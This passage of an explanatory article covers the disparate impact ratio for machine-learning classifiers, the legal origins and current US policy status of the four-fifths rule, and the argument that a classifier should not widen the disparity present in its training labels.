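# The disparate impact ratio for classifiers and the rule against amplifying bias in training data

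## What the disparate impact ratio measures

The disparate impact ratio compares how often two groups receive a favourable decision, such as a loan or a job interview. It divides the rate for the disadvantaged group by the rate for the advantaged group. Equal rates give a ratio of 1, and lower values mean a larger disparity. A ratio below 0.8 has long been a warning sign in US practice. Computer scientists now apply the measure to classifiers, which are rules, usually learned from data, that give each person a yes or a no.

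Take a bank that uses a classifier to decide on loans. It holds records of past applicants. Each record contains some features, such as income and credit history, and a label, here whether the applicant repaid. A learning algorithm searches these records for patterns and produces a rule g, which turns the features X of an applicant into a decision: g(X) = 1 for approval, g(X) = 0 for refusal. Sex is the protected attribute S, the characteristic that splits applicants into the groups under comparison, with S = 0 for women (the disadvantaged group in this example) and S = 1 for men. Suppose the decisions come out like this:

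| | Women (S = 0) | Men (S = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 48 | 90 |
| Refused | 72 | 60 |
| Total | 120 | 150 |

A group's selection rate is the share of its members who receive the favourable decision. Here, 48 of 120 women and 90 of 150 men are approved, so the selection rates are 0.40 and 0.60. The disparate impact ratio is the women's rate divided by the men's, 0.40/0.60 = 0.67, which means women are approved at two thirds the rate of men.

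The same calculation works on the labels. Besse, del Barrio and colleagues (2020), in *A survey of bias in Machine Learning*, write the ratio for the data and the ratio for the classifier as

DI(Y,S) = P(Y = 1 | S = 0) / P(Y = 1 | S = 1)

DI(g,X,S) = P(g(X) = 1 | S = 0) / P(g(X) = 1 | S = 1)

where Y is the label, 1 if favourable, and P(A | B) is the probability of A among people for whom B holds. With counts in place of probabilities, let n₁₀ be the number of people with outcome 1 in group 0, and so on for the other three cells of the table. The estimate is then n₁₀/(n₀₀ + n₁₀) divided by n₁₁/(n₀₁ + n₁₁).

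Suppose the 270 applicants come from the bank's past records, and that 60 of the 120 women and 90 of the 150 men repaid. The shares who repaid, 0.50 and 0.60, are the two groups' base rates, and their ratio, the data ratio, is 0.83. Besse and colleagues ask how close a classifier's ratio is to 1 and whether it is below the data ratio.

A classifier's disparate impact ratio depends on the cut-off for approval as well as the learned model. Most models first compute a score, such as an estimated probability of repayment, and somebody then chooses the cut-off. When the two groups have different score distributions, their relative selection rates change with the cut-off, as Raghavan and Kim (2024) point out in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*. An employer can choose a cut-off to get an acceptable ratio while the model's ranking still favours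 one group. That ranking can still affect who is hired if a recruiter later works through the list from the top.

### A ratio of 1, and ratios above it

The ratio is 1 exactly when the decision is statistically independent of the protected attribute. If the ratio is 1, both groups have the same selection rate c, so the overall selection rate is also c. The probability that a random applicant is a woman whom the bank approves is then c times the share of women, which is the product that independence requires. The same holds for refusals, because both groups have refusal rate 1 − c. Conversely, if the decision is independent of sex, knowing an applicant's sex does not change the probability of approval, so the two selection rates are equal.

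Independence also means that the decision carries no information about the group. In the lending example it carries some, because women are 44% of the applicants (120 of 270) but only 35% of the people with a loan (48 of 138). At a ratio of 1, both figures would be 44%. This condition is usually called statistical parity, and *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) also lists the names equal acceptance rate, demographic parity, group fairness and benchmarking. In *Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory*, Del Barrio, Gamboa and colleagues (2018) say that exact parity is often unrealistic and use the ratio to measure how far a classifier falls short of it. They assume that both selection rates are above zero. If the bank approves no men, the ratio is undefined. If it approves only men, the ratio is 0 no matter what share of them it approves.

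When the ratio is above 1, the group labelled S = 0 receives the favourable decision more often. Swapping the labels in the lending example changes the ratio from 0.67 to 1.5. Most definitions assume that the analyst has assigned S = 0 to the group with the lower rate, and a one-sided test ("at least 0.8") then passes every value above 1. *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates* (2025) uses a two-sided test that requires each group's rate to be at least 0.8 times the other's, so the ratio must lie between 0.8 and 1.25. Swapping the labels changes only the sign of the ratio's natural logarithm, which is about −0.41 for 0.67 and +0.41 for 1.5. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) shows how to express its own measure of disparity in log-ratio units.

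The terms are easy to confuse because a low ratio means a strong disparate impact. Del Barrio and colleagues say a classifier "has disparate impact at level τ" when its ratio is τ or less. Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, say a data set has disparate impact when its ratio is 0.8 or less. At that threshold, a classifier with a ratio of 0.3 has disparate impact and one with a ratio of 0.95 does not. Feldman and colleagues also state the condition using the reciprocal, with the advantaged group in the numerator, which makes the threshold "above 1.25". Besse and colleagues slip in one passage, describing the disparate impacts of their predictions as "higher" than those of the data when the ratios are lower.

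### Approvals or refusals, ratio or difference

For a yes-or-no decision, the ratio can change greatly depending on whether it compares approval rates or refusal rates. If a bank approves 98% of women and 99% of men, the ratio of approval rates is 0.99, which looks like near-perfect parity. But the bank refuses 2% of women and 1% of men, so the ratio of refusal rates is 2.

The refusal ratio is generally not the reciprocal of the approval ratio, as *Statistical Approaches for Assessing Disparate Impact in Fair Housing Cases* (2023) warns, even though the customary thresholds for the two (0.8 for approvals and 1.25 for refusals) are reciprocals. If men's approval rate is q and the approval ratio is r, women's approval rate is rq and the refusal ratio is (1 − rq)/(1 − q). When r is 0.8, the refusal ratio is 1.02 if q is 0.1, 1.2 if q is 0.5, and 2.8 if q is 0.9. In the lending example, the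 two ratios (0.67 and 1.5) are reciprocals only because the approval rates, 0.40 and 0.60, add up to 1.

This matters in practice when a model predicts the bad outcome, as many lending models do. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) tested models of loan default on data from Lending Club, a US online lender. One model flagged borrowers in the lowest income quartile as likely defaulters 2.778 times as often as borrowers in the highest, but it flagged fewer than 4% of borrowers in every quartile. If a lender rejected exactly the borrowers the model flagged, the ratio of the lowest quartile's approval rate to the highest quartile's would be above 0.96.

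The difference between two selection rates stays the same size whether one counts selections or rejections, since 98% and 99% are one percentage point apart and so are 2% and 1%. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) uses this difference to define statistical parity. A yes-or-no decision satisfies parity "up to bias ε" when the two groups' selection rates differ by at most ε. But the difference and the ratio can rank the same cases in opposite orders. Raghavan and Kim compare an employer that hires 2% of white and 1.5% of Black applicants with one that hires 90% and 73%. The first has a ratio of 0.75 and a gap of half a percentage point, while the second has a ratio of 0.81 and a gap of 17 points. If Black applicants had been hired at the white rate, the first employer would have hired 5 more out of every 1,000, and the second 170 more. Only the first employer's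 ratio falls below 0.8, but Raghavan and Kim doubt that this employer poses the more serious threat to equal opportunity.

When rates are very low, even a small gap between groups can produce a large ratio. *FairLens* (Khazaie, Radwan and Raza, 2026) tested models that process both images and text on questions about photographs of people's faces, and measured how often the answers portrayed the person negatively (the adverse rate). On healthcare questions, InternVL3 had an adverse rate of 0.1% for Asian faces and 0.9% for Black faces, a gap of 0.8 points and a ratio of 9. LLaMA-3.2-Vision had rates of 46.2% for women and 58.0% for men, a gap of 11.8 points and a ratio of 1.3. The ratio of 9 is fragile because the test set contained 171 Asian faces and six healthcare questions with an adverse option, so a rate of 0.1% amounts to about one answer.

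The same intervention can bring the ratio closer to 1 while widening the gap. In a model of default on agricultural loans, Narla applied a correction that moved the ratio of partnerships to corporations from 0.653 to 1.042, but the widest gap between business types grew from 0.9 to 3.1 points. The predicted default rate had risen from about 2% to between 16% and 19% for every type of business, and at those higher rates a small relative difference is a larger absolute one. Khazaie and colleagues report both the gap and the ratio, which seems right, and the selection rates should be reported with them.

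### More than two groups

The formula compares two groups, so an attribute with more than two values, such as race, requires a choice of which groups to compare. Feldman and colleagues designate one majority group and compare every other group with it. The US guidelines behind the 0.8 threshold compare each group with the one that has the highest selection rate. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* compares each subgroup with everyone outside it, and Khazaie and colleagues divide the highest rate by the lowest.

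These conventions can lead to different conclusions about the same decisions. Suppose groups A, B and C have 500, 300 and 200 members and selection rates of 0.60, 0.45 and 0.30. Group B's ratio is 0.75 when compared with group A alone. It rises to 0.875 when compared with groups A and C together, because group C's low rate brings their combined rate down to 0.514.

When a measure uses only the highest and lowest group rates, a tiny group can determine the result. One of Narla's test sets, drawn from records of US criminal defendants, included seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant. A group of one can only have a rate of 0 or 1. For one model, the widest gap in rates was 0.857 across all groups and 0.361 after Narla excluded groups with fewer than 30 people. Choosing in advance which two groups to compare avoids this problem but ignores the other groups.

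### What equal selection rates leave open

The classifier ratio depends only on the decisions and the group memberships. This is an advantage when nobody has the true labels, which del Barrio and colleagues regard as common. But it also means that decisions of any quality can have a ratio of 1. Besse and colleagues give the example of a bank that tosses a coin for each applicant. Its ratio is 1, apart from chance variation, because the coin's decisions are independent of any protected attribute. The decisions are also useless, because they are independent of everything else about the applicant.

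Nor does the ratio fix the level of the rates. The correction that Narla applied to the Lending Club model brought its ratio from 2.778 down to 0.973, and it did so by flagging about 40% of borrowers in every quartile, when only 20% in the data had defaulted. The uncorrected model had flagged fewer than 4% in every quartile, so the correction made a default flag far more likely for borrowers at every income level, the lowest included. (Part of the rise may come from a change in what the software optimised, which Narla did not separate from the effect of the correction.)

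Dwork and colleagues give three counterexamples in which parity holds but the outcome for individuals is "blatantly unfair". In one, which requires no bad intent, the most talented students in a minority go into engineering and the less talented go into finance, while the reverse is true in the majority. An employer who wants talent and recruits from finance at equal rates will get the strongest members of the majority and the weaker members of the minority, because the employer ignores group membership.

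In their second counterexample, the self-fulfilling prophecy, a firm deliberately picks unqualified members of a group to justify later discrimination against it. They mention a milder variant, in which firms under audit interview enough minority candidates but take less care to invite the strongest. In the lending example, the bank could approve exactly the 90 men who will repay and choose 72 women by lot, of whom 36 will repay. Both selection rates would be 60% and the ratio would be 1. But the bank would have refused 24 creditworthy women and no creditworthy men, and half of the women with loans would default, so the next year's records would make women look like bad borrowers. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023), in the textbook chapter *Classification*, add that this can happen without malice, for instance when a company has much more training data on one group and so makes fewer mistakes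 about it.

An identity in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (2026) shows why the ratio misses such cases:

selection rate = base rate × true positive rate + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate

The true positive rate is the share of people with the favourable label who are approved, and the false positive rate is the share of people with the unfavourable label who are approved. The men and women above have the same selection rate even though their error rates are quite different. The selection rate is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6 for the men and 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6 for the women.

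Two other criteria use the labels. A classifier satisfies equalized odds when its true positive rate and its false positive rate are each the same in every group. If those rates were 0.8 and 0.2 respectively for both women and men, the bank would approve 50% of women and 56% of men, a ratio of 0.89. Equalized odds therefore does not in general give statistical parity when base rates differ.

A score is calibrated within groups if, in every group, a share p of the people with score p have the favourable label. If a credit score is calibrated by sex, 70% of the women and 70% of the men with a score of 0.7 repay. *Mapping the Tradeoffs and Limitations of Algorithmic Fairness*, by Benger and Ligett, uses the more general terms "separation" for equalized odds and "sufficiency" for calibration within groups.

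The remaining counterexample from Dwork and colleagues shows that parity for women as a whole does not imply parity for every subset of women. The bank could approve all 60 women under forty and only 12 of the 60 older women, and still approve 72 of 120. In their own example, a seller shows an advertisement at equal rates to minority members who probably want the product and to majority members who almost certainly do not, so the clicks come mostly from the minority.

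Dwork and colleagues still don't dismiss parity. They note that it neutralises features that stand in for the protected attribute, and they describe what can go wrong without it. Suppose a minority makes up a tenth of the population, and a lender shows a plainer loan offer to people with low credit scores, who include nine tenths of the minority and one tenth of the majority. A rule that treats people with similar scores alike allows this. A lender hostile to the minority could then replace the plainer offer with a message designed to drive customers away, losing most of its minority customers while keeping most of the others.

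## The legal origin and force of the four-fifths threshold

The 0.8 threshold comes from American employment law, where officials first used it as a shortcut for deciding which employers to investigate. It rests on Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids employers to discriminate because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In 1971 the Supreme Court had to decide whether this ban covers requirements that an employer adopts without meaning to discriminate.

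In Griggs v. Duke Power Co., the company required a high-school education or a pass on a standard intelligence test. Both requirements had a disproportionate effect on Black applicants and employees, and neither had much to do with how well people did the work. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court still ruled against the company, holding that Congress had aimed Title VII at the consequences of employment practices and not simply at the motives behind them. An employer could still defend a requirement by showing it was related to job performance. The finding about intent is open to doubt, as the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel notes in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). Duke Power had rigidly segregated its jobs by race, and it introduced a new test requirement on the day Title VII took effect.

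Lawyers call this form of liability disparate impact, and they call intentional discrimination disparate treatment. The Court in Griggs did not say how large a disparity has to be to create liability.

### A compromise between 70% and 90%

Watkins and Chen (2024), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, trace the four-fifths threshold to California, where its earliest mention is in 1972 guidance for the state's Fair Employment Practice Commission (some of the computer science literature gives 1971). They found no official explanation for the choice of four fifths, but they quote a recollection of the drafters' meeting that describes two compromises. The drafters wanted a statistical test as the primary step, but the commission's staff, who would have to apply the guidance, could not carry one out. The drafters also disagreed about the threshold, with some wanting 70% and others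 90%. They settled on 80% and agreed that if a procedure passed at that level, there would be no reason to test it for statistical significance.

The earliest federal mention that Watkins and Chen found is a 1974 memo in which the office that oversaw government contractors used the ratio to decide when to look more closely. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, also had reason to want a quick filter. In 1978 its chair, Eleanor Holmes Norton, spoke of the need to sort through an estimated 80,000 investigations a year and prioritize those with the most money at stake.

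### The 1978 Guidelines and their exceptions

In 1978 the EEOC, the Civil Service Commission and the Departments of Justice and Labor issued the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the Guidelines, a selection procedure with an adverse impact on a race, sex or ethnic group counts as discriminatory unless the employer has validated it by producing evidence that it measures or predicts something important for the job. The agencies do not ask for validation of a procedure that has no adverse impact.

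The agencies wrote that they would "generally" regard a ratio below four fifths as evidence of adverse impact, and would generally not regard a higher one as such evidence. Raghavan and Kim note that a ratio above 0.8 can still indicate adverse impact if the difference is statistically and practically significant, and that a ratio below 0.8 may not if the numbers are small. For example, an employer who hires three of ten men and two of ten women has a ratio of 0.67. If the employer had hired one more woman and one fewer man, the ratio would be the same, but men would have the lower hiring rate.

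The agencies also recognised that the pool of applicants affects the ratio. An employer that actively recruits from a disadvantaged group may attract many more applicants than it can hire, which lowers that group's selection rate. An employer with a reputation for discrimination may discourage all but the most confident applicants from that group, which can raise the group's selection rate.

In answers to questions about the Guidelines, the agencies wrote that the four-fifths rule of thumb "is not intended as a legal definition" and was meant to keep their attention on serious discrepancies. They also ruled out using the Guidelines to resolve individual complaints of discrimination.

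Employers still had a strong reason to care about the threshold, because validation is expensive. An employer can validate a test by showing that scores correlate with job performance, that its content is representative of the job, or that it measures a trait important for doing the job well. The Office of Legal Counsel counts 34, 19 and 25 "essential" documentation requirements for these three methods. An employer who kept every ratio above 0.8 could usually avoid all of them.

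### Where the ratio fits in a lawsuit

The legal test that courts now apply dates from 1991. Two years earlier, in Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio, the Supreme Court had rejected a claim that relied solely on the high share of nonwhite workers in a salmon company's cannery jobs and their low share in its other jobs. The Court required plaintiffs to identify the particular practice that caused a disparity. It also left plaintiffs with the burden of persuading the court that the practice had no business justification. In the Civil Rights Act of 1991, Congress put the burden of justification on the employer and kept the requirement of a particular practice. A claim that gets as far as trial now has three steps:

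1. The plaintiff shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact.

The ratio bears on only part of the first step of a disparate impact case. In an example from Raghavan and Kim, 67% of Black applicants and 90% of white applicants pass a hiring test, giving a ratio of 0.74. That figure measures the size of the disparity, but it does not show whether the test caused it, whether scores predict performance, or whether another test would work as well with a smaller gap. An employer can therefore win despite a ratio of 0.74 by showing that the test is job-related, or lose with a ratio of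 0.85 if the gap is statistically significant and the test has no justification.

Courts have generally declined to adopt the four-fifths rule as their test, even for measuring the disparity. In Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust (1988), the Supreme Court said the rule had not provided "more than a rule of thumb for the courts", and several federal appeals courts have agreed. Judges rely more on tests of statistical significance, and sometimes use the ratio to decide whether a difference is large enough to matter. Raghavan and Kim conclude that a ratio below 0.8 is neither necessary nor sufficient for a finding of disparate impact. They add that very few plaintiffs win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative.

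The choice of comparison population is also open to dispute. Watkins and Chen give the example of a fire department that hires from all of New York City to serve Brooklyn. A court would have to decide whether to compare its firefighters with the population of Brooklyn or of the whole city. Some claims have failed because the plaintiffs chose too broad a population.

The threshold has little legal standing outside employment. Watkins and Chen found no mention of it in the US fair-lending regulations, so those regulations do not set 0.8 as a standard for the bank in the lending example. The Justice Department warns in its manual on discrimination in federally funded programmes that the four-fifths rule does not suit every kind of disparity.

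### From rule of thumb to definition

Computer scientists needed a precise criterion, so Feldman and colleagues turned the Guidelines' four-fifths threshold into a definition of disparate impact. This is a much stronger statement than the agencies made. The definition omits the word "generally" and the exceptions for small numbers and for smaller differences that are significant. It doesn't mention a particular practice, a cause or a justification, and it applies to any data with a protected attribute and a yes-or-no outcome.

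Watkins and Chen call the metric's name an imperfect synecdoche, because a part has taken the name of the whole. "Disparate impact" can mean a body of law, a court's finding that someone has broken that law, or the legal reasoning that leads to the finding. Computer scientists have added a fourth meaning, the metric, and have built it into widely used fairness software. A developer who reports "no disparate impact" at a ratio of 0.82 may give an employer false assurance about the law, and one who reports disparate impact at 0.78 may be announcing a violation that no court would find. Watkins and Chen also object that the metric implies a moral judgment that the original rule did not. The agencies treated a low ratio as a reason to look more closely, but in the software it counts as a fault in the model.

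These objections concern the name and the cut-off more than the arithmetic, and they are much weaker if nobody presents 0.8 as the line between lawful and unlawful.

### Auditing past decisions and optimising a model to pass

Raghavan and Kim are mainly concerned with how developers use the four-fifths threshold. Courts compare selection rates after an employer has made its decisions, to judge whether a practice has disadvantaged a group enough to need a justification. Developers use the same comparison in advance, as a target. In the research literature, this means having a learning algorithm find the most accurate model whose ratio is at least 0.8. Commercial developers often do it by hand. They build a model, compare selection rates across groups, remove the attributes that contribute to any large difference, and repeat until the model passes.

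A test result is less informative when the model was built to pass the test. Raghavan and Kim point out that building a model this way can be a means of avoiding litigation. If the model satisfies the statistical test that a court is likely to apply, a plaintiff may be unable to show a disparity. The employer then never has to show that the model's scores are related to the job, which is the question that mattered in Griggs.

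Automation also removes some human judgement. Industrial psychologists have long checked tests against the four-fifths ratio before using them, but they weighed the result alongside the test's validity and the available alternatives. When an algorithm enforces the ratio, the developer may never learn which other models were possible. Unless the developer rules this out, the chosen model might rely heavily on something undesirable, such as where a candidate studied.

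Developers also have better information than a court. Their training data include outcomes, so they can check how accurate a model is for each group. This is often impossible after the fact because nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have performed. Raghavan and Kim want regulators to encourage the use of this information, and they would combine comparisons of selection rates with other tests.

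It is still acceptable to consider selection rates when building a model. If two models predict equally well, the law's search for a less discriminatory alternative should encourage developers to choose the one with the higher ratio. In lending, as Watkins and Chen note, regulators may ask a bank for evidence that its model is the least discriminatory of those that provide enough value. A developer who stops searching once the ratio reaches 0.8 has not produced that evidence.

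### The case for keeping the ratio as a screen

The original use of the ratio is easier to defend. An agency with tens of thousands of complaints cannot carry out a full legal analysis of each, so it needs some way to choose which ones to analyze. Anyone who has the decisions by group can compute and understand the ratio.

Watkins and Chen reply that the rule made sense when statistical training and computing were scarce, and that they no longer are. The office that oversees federal contractors, whose predecessor wrote the 1974 memo, has dropped the ratio from its compliance manual. Their reply is a good answer to the argument that significance tests are too burdensome, since a test now takes no longer than a division. But a significance test does not measure how large a disparity is. With enough data it will detect differences too small to justify legal action, as Raghavan and Kim acknowledge.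 If a classifier selects 50% of 100,000 men and 49% of 100,000 women, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, yet the ratio is 0.98. Automated screening produces data on this scale, so a threshold for the size of a disparity is arguably more useful now than it was in 1978.

The ratio is probably best used as one of two filters, alongside a significance test, with room to investigate cases that pass. The 0.8 threshold isn't special in that role, and an agency with more staff could reasonably set it at 0.9. Such a screen also can't be applied to some newer tools. A program that extracts skills from a CV or writes a paragraph about a candidate makes no yes-or-no decision, so it has no selection rate.

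### Federal policy since April 2025

The federal government has meanwhile turned against disparate-impact liability as a whole. On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, "Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy", to eliminate such liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". The order directed agencies to give its enforcement low priority. The EEOC stopped pursuing disparate-impact claims, and on 4 June 2026 it issued an enforcement plan that formally put intentional discrimination first, as the National Law Review reported.

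Five days later, the Office of Legal Counsel, which gives legal advice within the executive branch, issued its opinion. The EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, had asked whether Title VII's disparate-impact provisions were constitutional as the EEOC interpreted them, and the Office concluded that they were not.

The Office's argument starts from the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, which forbids the government to discriminate intentionally by race but does not require equal results. The government also may not push private employers into discrimination that it could not practise itself. The Office then argues that nearly every job requirement has a disparate impact on some group. If a disparity is enough to put an employer at risk, the employer's safest course is to manage the racial composition of its workforce, which is intentional discrimination.

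The Office's chief example is Ricci v. DeStefano (2009). The New Haven, Connecticut, fire department held a promotion exam on which white firefighters did better than others, and the city threw out the results for fear of a disparate-impact suit. The Supreme Court held that throwing them out was disparate treatment, because the city had no "strong basis in evidence" to believe it would have been liable. The majority left the constitutional question open. Justice Scalia wrote separately that a "war between disparate impact and equal protection" would come sooner or later.

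The Office does not conclude that the statute is void. It proposes to save the statute by reading it narrowly, as a tool for detecting practices that reflect "a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination". This reading makes each step harder for plaintiffs:

| | The 1991 Act | The Office of Legal Counsel's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Disparity and cause | The plaintiff shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact | The plaintiff must plausibly allege the causal link at the outset and prove it later |
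| Business necessity | The employer shows that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity | Courts presume that practices such as aptitude tests and background checks are job-related; only a practice with no plausible link to the job can create liability |
| Alternative | The plaintiff shows that the employer refuses an alternative with less impact | The plaintiff proves that the alternative is equally effective, cost included; a reasonable doubt about this favours the employer |

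On this reading the Guidelines are unlawful because their validation requirements go far beyond a plausible link to the job. The Office never mentions the four-fifths ratio, but under its reading the ratio would matter little, because an employer with a ratio of 0.5 would need to show only a plausible link between its test and the job. JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC 'disparate impact' policies* (2026) quotes the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, as saying that the opinion would let businesses "hire based on performance".

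Charlotte Burrows and Jenny Yang, who both used to chair the EEOC, issued a rebuttal with other former officials of the agency on 1 July. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026), a law firm's note to employers, sets out their arguments. They say that Title VII has also prohibited practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities since 1964, so it was never only about motive. They argue that the majority in Ricci had already reconciled the rules on disparate treatment and disparate impact, and that the Office relies instead on Scalia's opinion, which no other justice joined. They also say that the Office offers no evidence that the established rules push employers into race-based decisions.

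The former officials also worry about AI because they expect the opinion to encourage employers to use screening tools that nobody has checked against the requirements of the job. Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, adds that such tools can reject qualified people for reasons that even the employer cannot explain.

The critics seem to be right about the text of the statute. Congress required the employer to demonstrate that a practice is job-related. Presuming that it is job-related shifts most of that burden back to the plaintiff, which comes close to the rule in Wards Cove that Congress overturned. Griggs also poses a problem for the Office's position, because the Court imposed liability there despite a finding that the company had not intended to discriminate. The Office replies that the company's history pointed to a serious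 risk of intentional discrimination.

It is harder to predict how the present Supreme Court would rule. In 2015 the Court allowed disparate-impact claims in housing but warned that liability for a statistical disparity alone would raise serious constitutional questions. In Louisiana v. Callais (2026) it limited part of the Voting Rights Act to cases with a strong inference of intentional discrimination, and the Office borrows its approach from that decision. The former officials answer that Callais concerned the drawing of electoral districts by race and has no bearing on employment.

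Other agencies soon followed the opinion. Effective 31 July, the Office of Personnel Management removed references to the Uniform Guidelines from the regulations on the federal government's own hiring. According to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*, the change has limited practical importance for private employers.

On 7 August the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, announced that it would no longer bring any disparate-impact claims. The *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and "Unfair Discrimination" Claims* argues that neither the FTC's founding statute nor the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which covers lending, authorises such claims. A footnote lists "the 4/5 Rule" among "suspect methodologies" for assessing disparities. The list also includes Fisher's exact test, a standard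 test of statistical significance, so the objection is not limited to the ratio. Consumer Finance Monitor notes that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had taken a similar view of the lending statute in April.

As far as public reports show, the EEOC has not finished withdrawing the Uniform Guidelines. It rescinded its guidelines on affirmative action at the end of June and its guidance on criminal records in October, but these are separate documents. Its published agenda splits the withdrawal in two. One rule would rescind the interpretive parts, including the validation framework, and another proposal covers record-keeping. According to the National Law Review, the agenda projected final action on the first in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027.

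By 20 October, the EEOC had sent a rescission to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The article describes the document being rescinded as decades-old guidelines that help employers avoid inadvertent discrimination in hiring. That description fits the Uniform Guidelines and most likely refers to their interpretive parts. No report of a completed review or a final rule had appeared by early December.

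### What remains in force

The statute has not changed. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* explains that the Office's opinion binds the EEOC, which asked for it, but is not a court ruling. Workers and applicants can still sue under Title VII, and judges will decide those cases under the 1991 Act and the Supreme Court's precedents. Many states have their own disparate-impact laws, and New York City requires audits of automated hiring tools. The executive order told the attorney general to consider whether federal law overrides such state laws, which is still an open question. Labour economists and lawyers quoted in Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* advise employers not to treat the opinion as permission to stop monitoring their selection tools.

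Employers who monitor the racial results of a practice and change it because of them now also risk being accused of intentional discrimination, according to *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate Impact Guidelines Violate Constitution* in the National Law Review. A developer who adjusts a model until its ratio meets the four-fifths threshold could face the same accusation.

If the EEOC rescinds the interpretive parts of the Guidelines, the four-fifths rule will lose its main official basis in federal employment law. Private lawsuits would be less affected, because the courts never adopted the threshold as their test. Employers would lose the assurance that the EEOC generally does not pursue those with ratios above 0.8, but this matters little while the EEOC brings no disparate-impact claims.

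The law compares groups of people who went through the same procedure. The 1991 Act, the Guidelines and the Office's opinion do not compare a classifier with the data it learned from. Suppose a company's past hiring decisions have a ratio of 0.60, and a classifier trained on them has a ratio of 0.70. The classifier has narrowed the disparity, but it still falls below four fifths. If the ratios are 0.95 and 0.85, the classifier has widened the disparity and still passes. The past decisions could become relevant if a plaintiff proposed the company's old procedure as the less discriminatory alternative. The plaintiff would then also have to show that the old procedure was as good as the classifier at finding capable workers, which the two ratios do not measure.

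## The argument that a classifier should not amplify its data's disparity

Some computer scientists do compare a classifier with its training data. Besse and colleagues write that the classifier ratio should be close to 1, and that it should at the very least not be smaller than the data ratio. A smaller ratio would mean that the classifier reinforces the discrimination in the reference data it learned from. The second part of this standard is the rule against amplification:

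DI(g,X,S) ≥ DI(Y,S)

Two years earlier, in *Confidence Intervals for Testing Disparate Impact in Fair Learning*, Besse, del Barrio and colleagues (2018) had suggested the same comparison more modestly, as a way to check whether a decision rule increases the discrimination in its training sample. They also said that some disparities may be acceptable.

The classifier in the lending example breaks the rule. Women repaid at 83% of the men's rate, but the bank approves them at only 67% of the men's rate.

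### The premises

Besse and colleagues state the rule without arguing for it at length. The argument behind it goes roughly like this:

1. A bank that approves one group less often than another owes a justification.
2. The justification it can offer is that the groups differ in the quality that matters, here the ability to repay. Its evidence is the labels.
3. A classifier that predicted every label correctly would approve exactly the people who repaid, so its ratio would equal the data ratio.
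4. The labels can therefore justify a disparity as large as their own, but no larger. If the classifier ratio is below the data ratio, the bank needs some other justification for the excess.

The bank approves 90 of 150 men. If its disparate impact ratio matched the ratio in the data, it would approve 60 of 120 women, but it approves 48. The repayment records might explain 60 of the 72 refusals, but they do not explain the other 12.

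Some philosophers defend a similar rule called base rate tracking, which requires the difference between two groups' average scores to equal the difference between their base rates. Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*, motivate it with the idea that groups should be treated differently only to the extent that they are relevantly different. *Reevaluating COMPAS*, which concerns a tool for predicting reoffending, reports that Eva considers base rate tracking at least a necessary condition of fairness. Base rate tracking is stricter than the rule against amplification because it also forbids a classifier to narrow a disparity.

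People who reject the argument usually either doubt that the labels are a good record of the quality that matters or think that a lender with imperfect information can justify a larger disparity than a lender with perfect information could.

### Construct, label and prediction

Besse and colleagues state the rule only in terms of the labels. Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews*, distinguish the construct (Y′), which is the attribute truly relevant to the decision, from the label (Y), which is what somebody recorded to stand for it, and from the model's prediction, g(X).

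In criminal sentencing, the construct is whether a defendant will commit another crime, and the label is whether the authorities record one. Yeom and Tschantz cite evidence that Black Americans are arrested more often than white Americans for the same crime, so they suspect that the label is racially biased. In university admissions, the construct is success at university, and a usable label is graduation within six years. This label misses people who take longer and still succeed, and some groups may include many of them.

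In their sense, a classifier amplifies disparity when the gap between the groups' selection rates is larger than the gap in the construct:

|P(g(X) = 1 | S = 0) − P(g(X) = 1 | S = 1)| > |P(Y′ = 1 | S = 0) − P(Y′ = 1 | S = 1)|

For outcomes with more than two values, each side becomes the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two groups' probabilities. A classifier that always matched the construct would have the same gap as the construct, so a classifier with a larger gap must sometimes differ from the construct.

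The right-hand side is usually impossible to compute because the construct is rarely observable. Yeom and Tschantz accept this and use the definition to determine which computable tests make sense in which circumstances.

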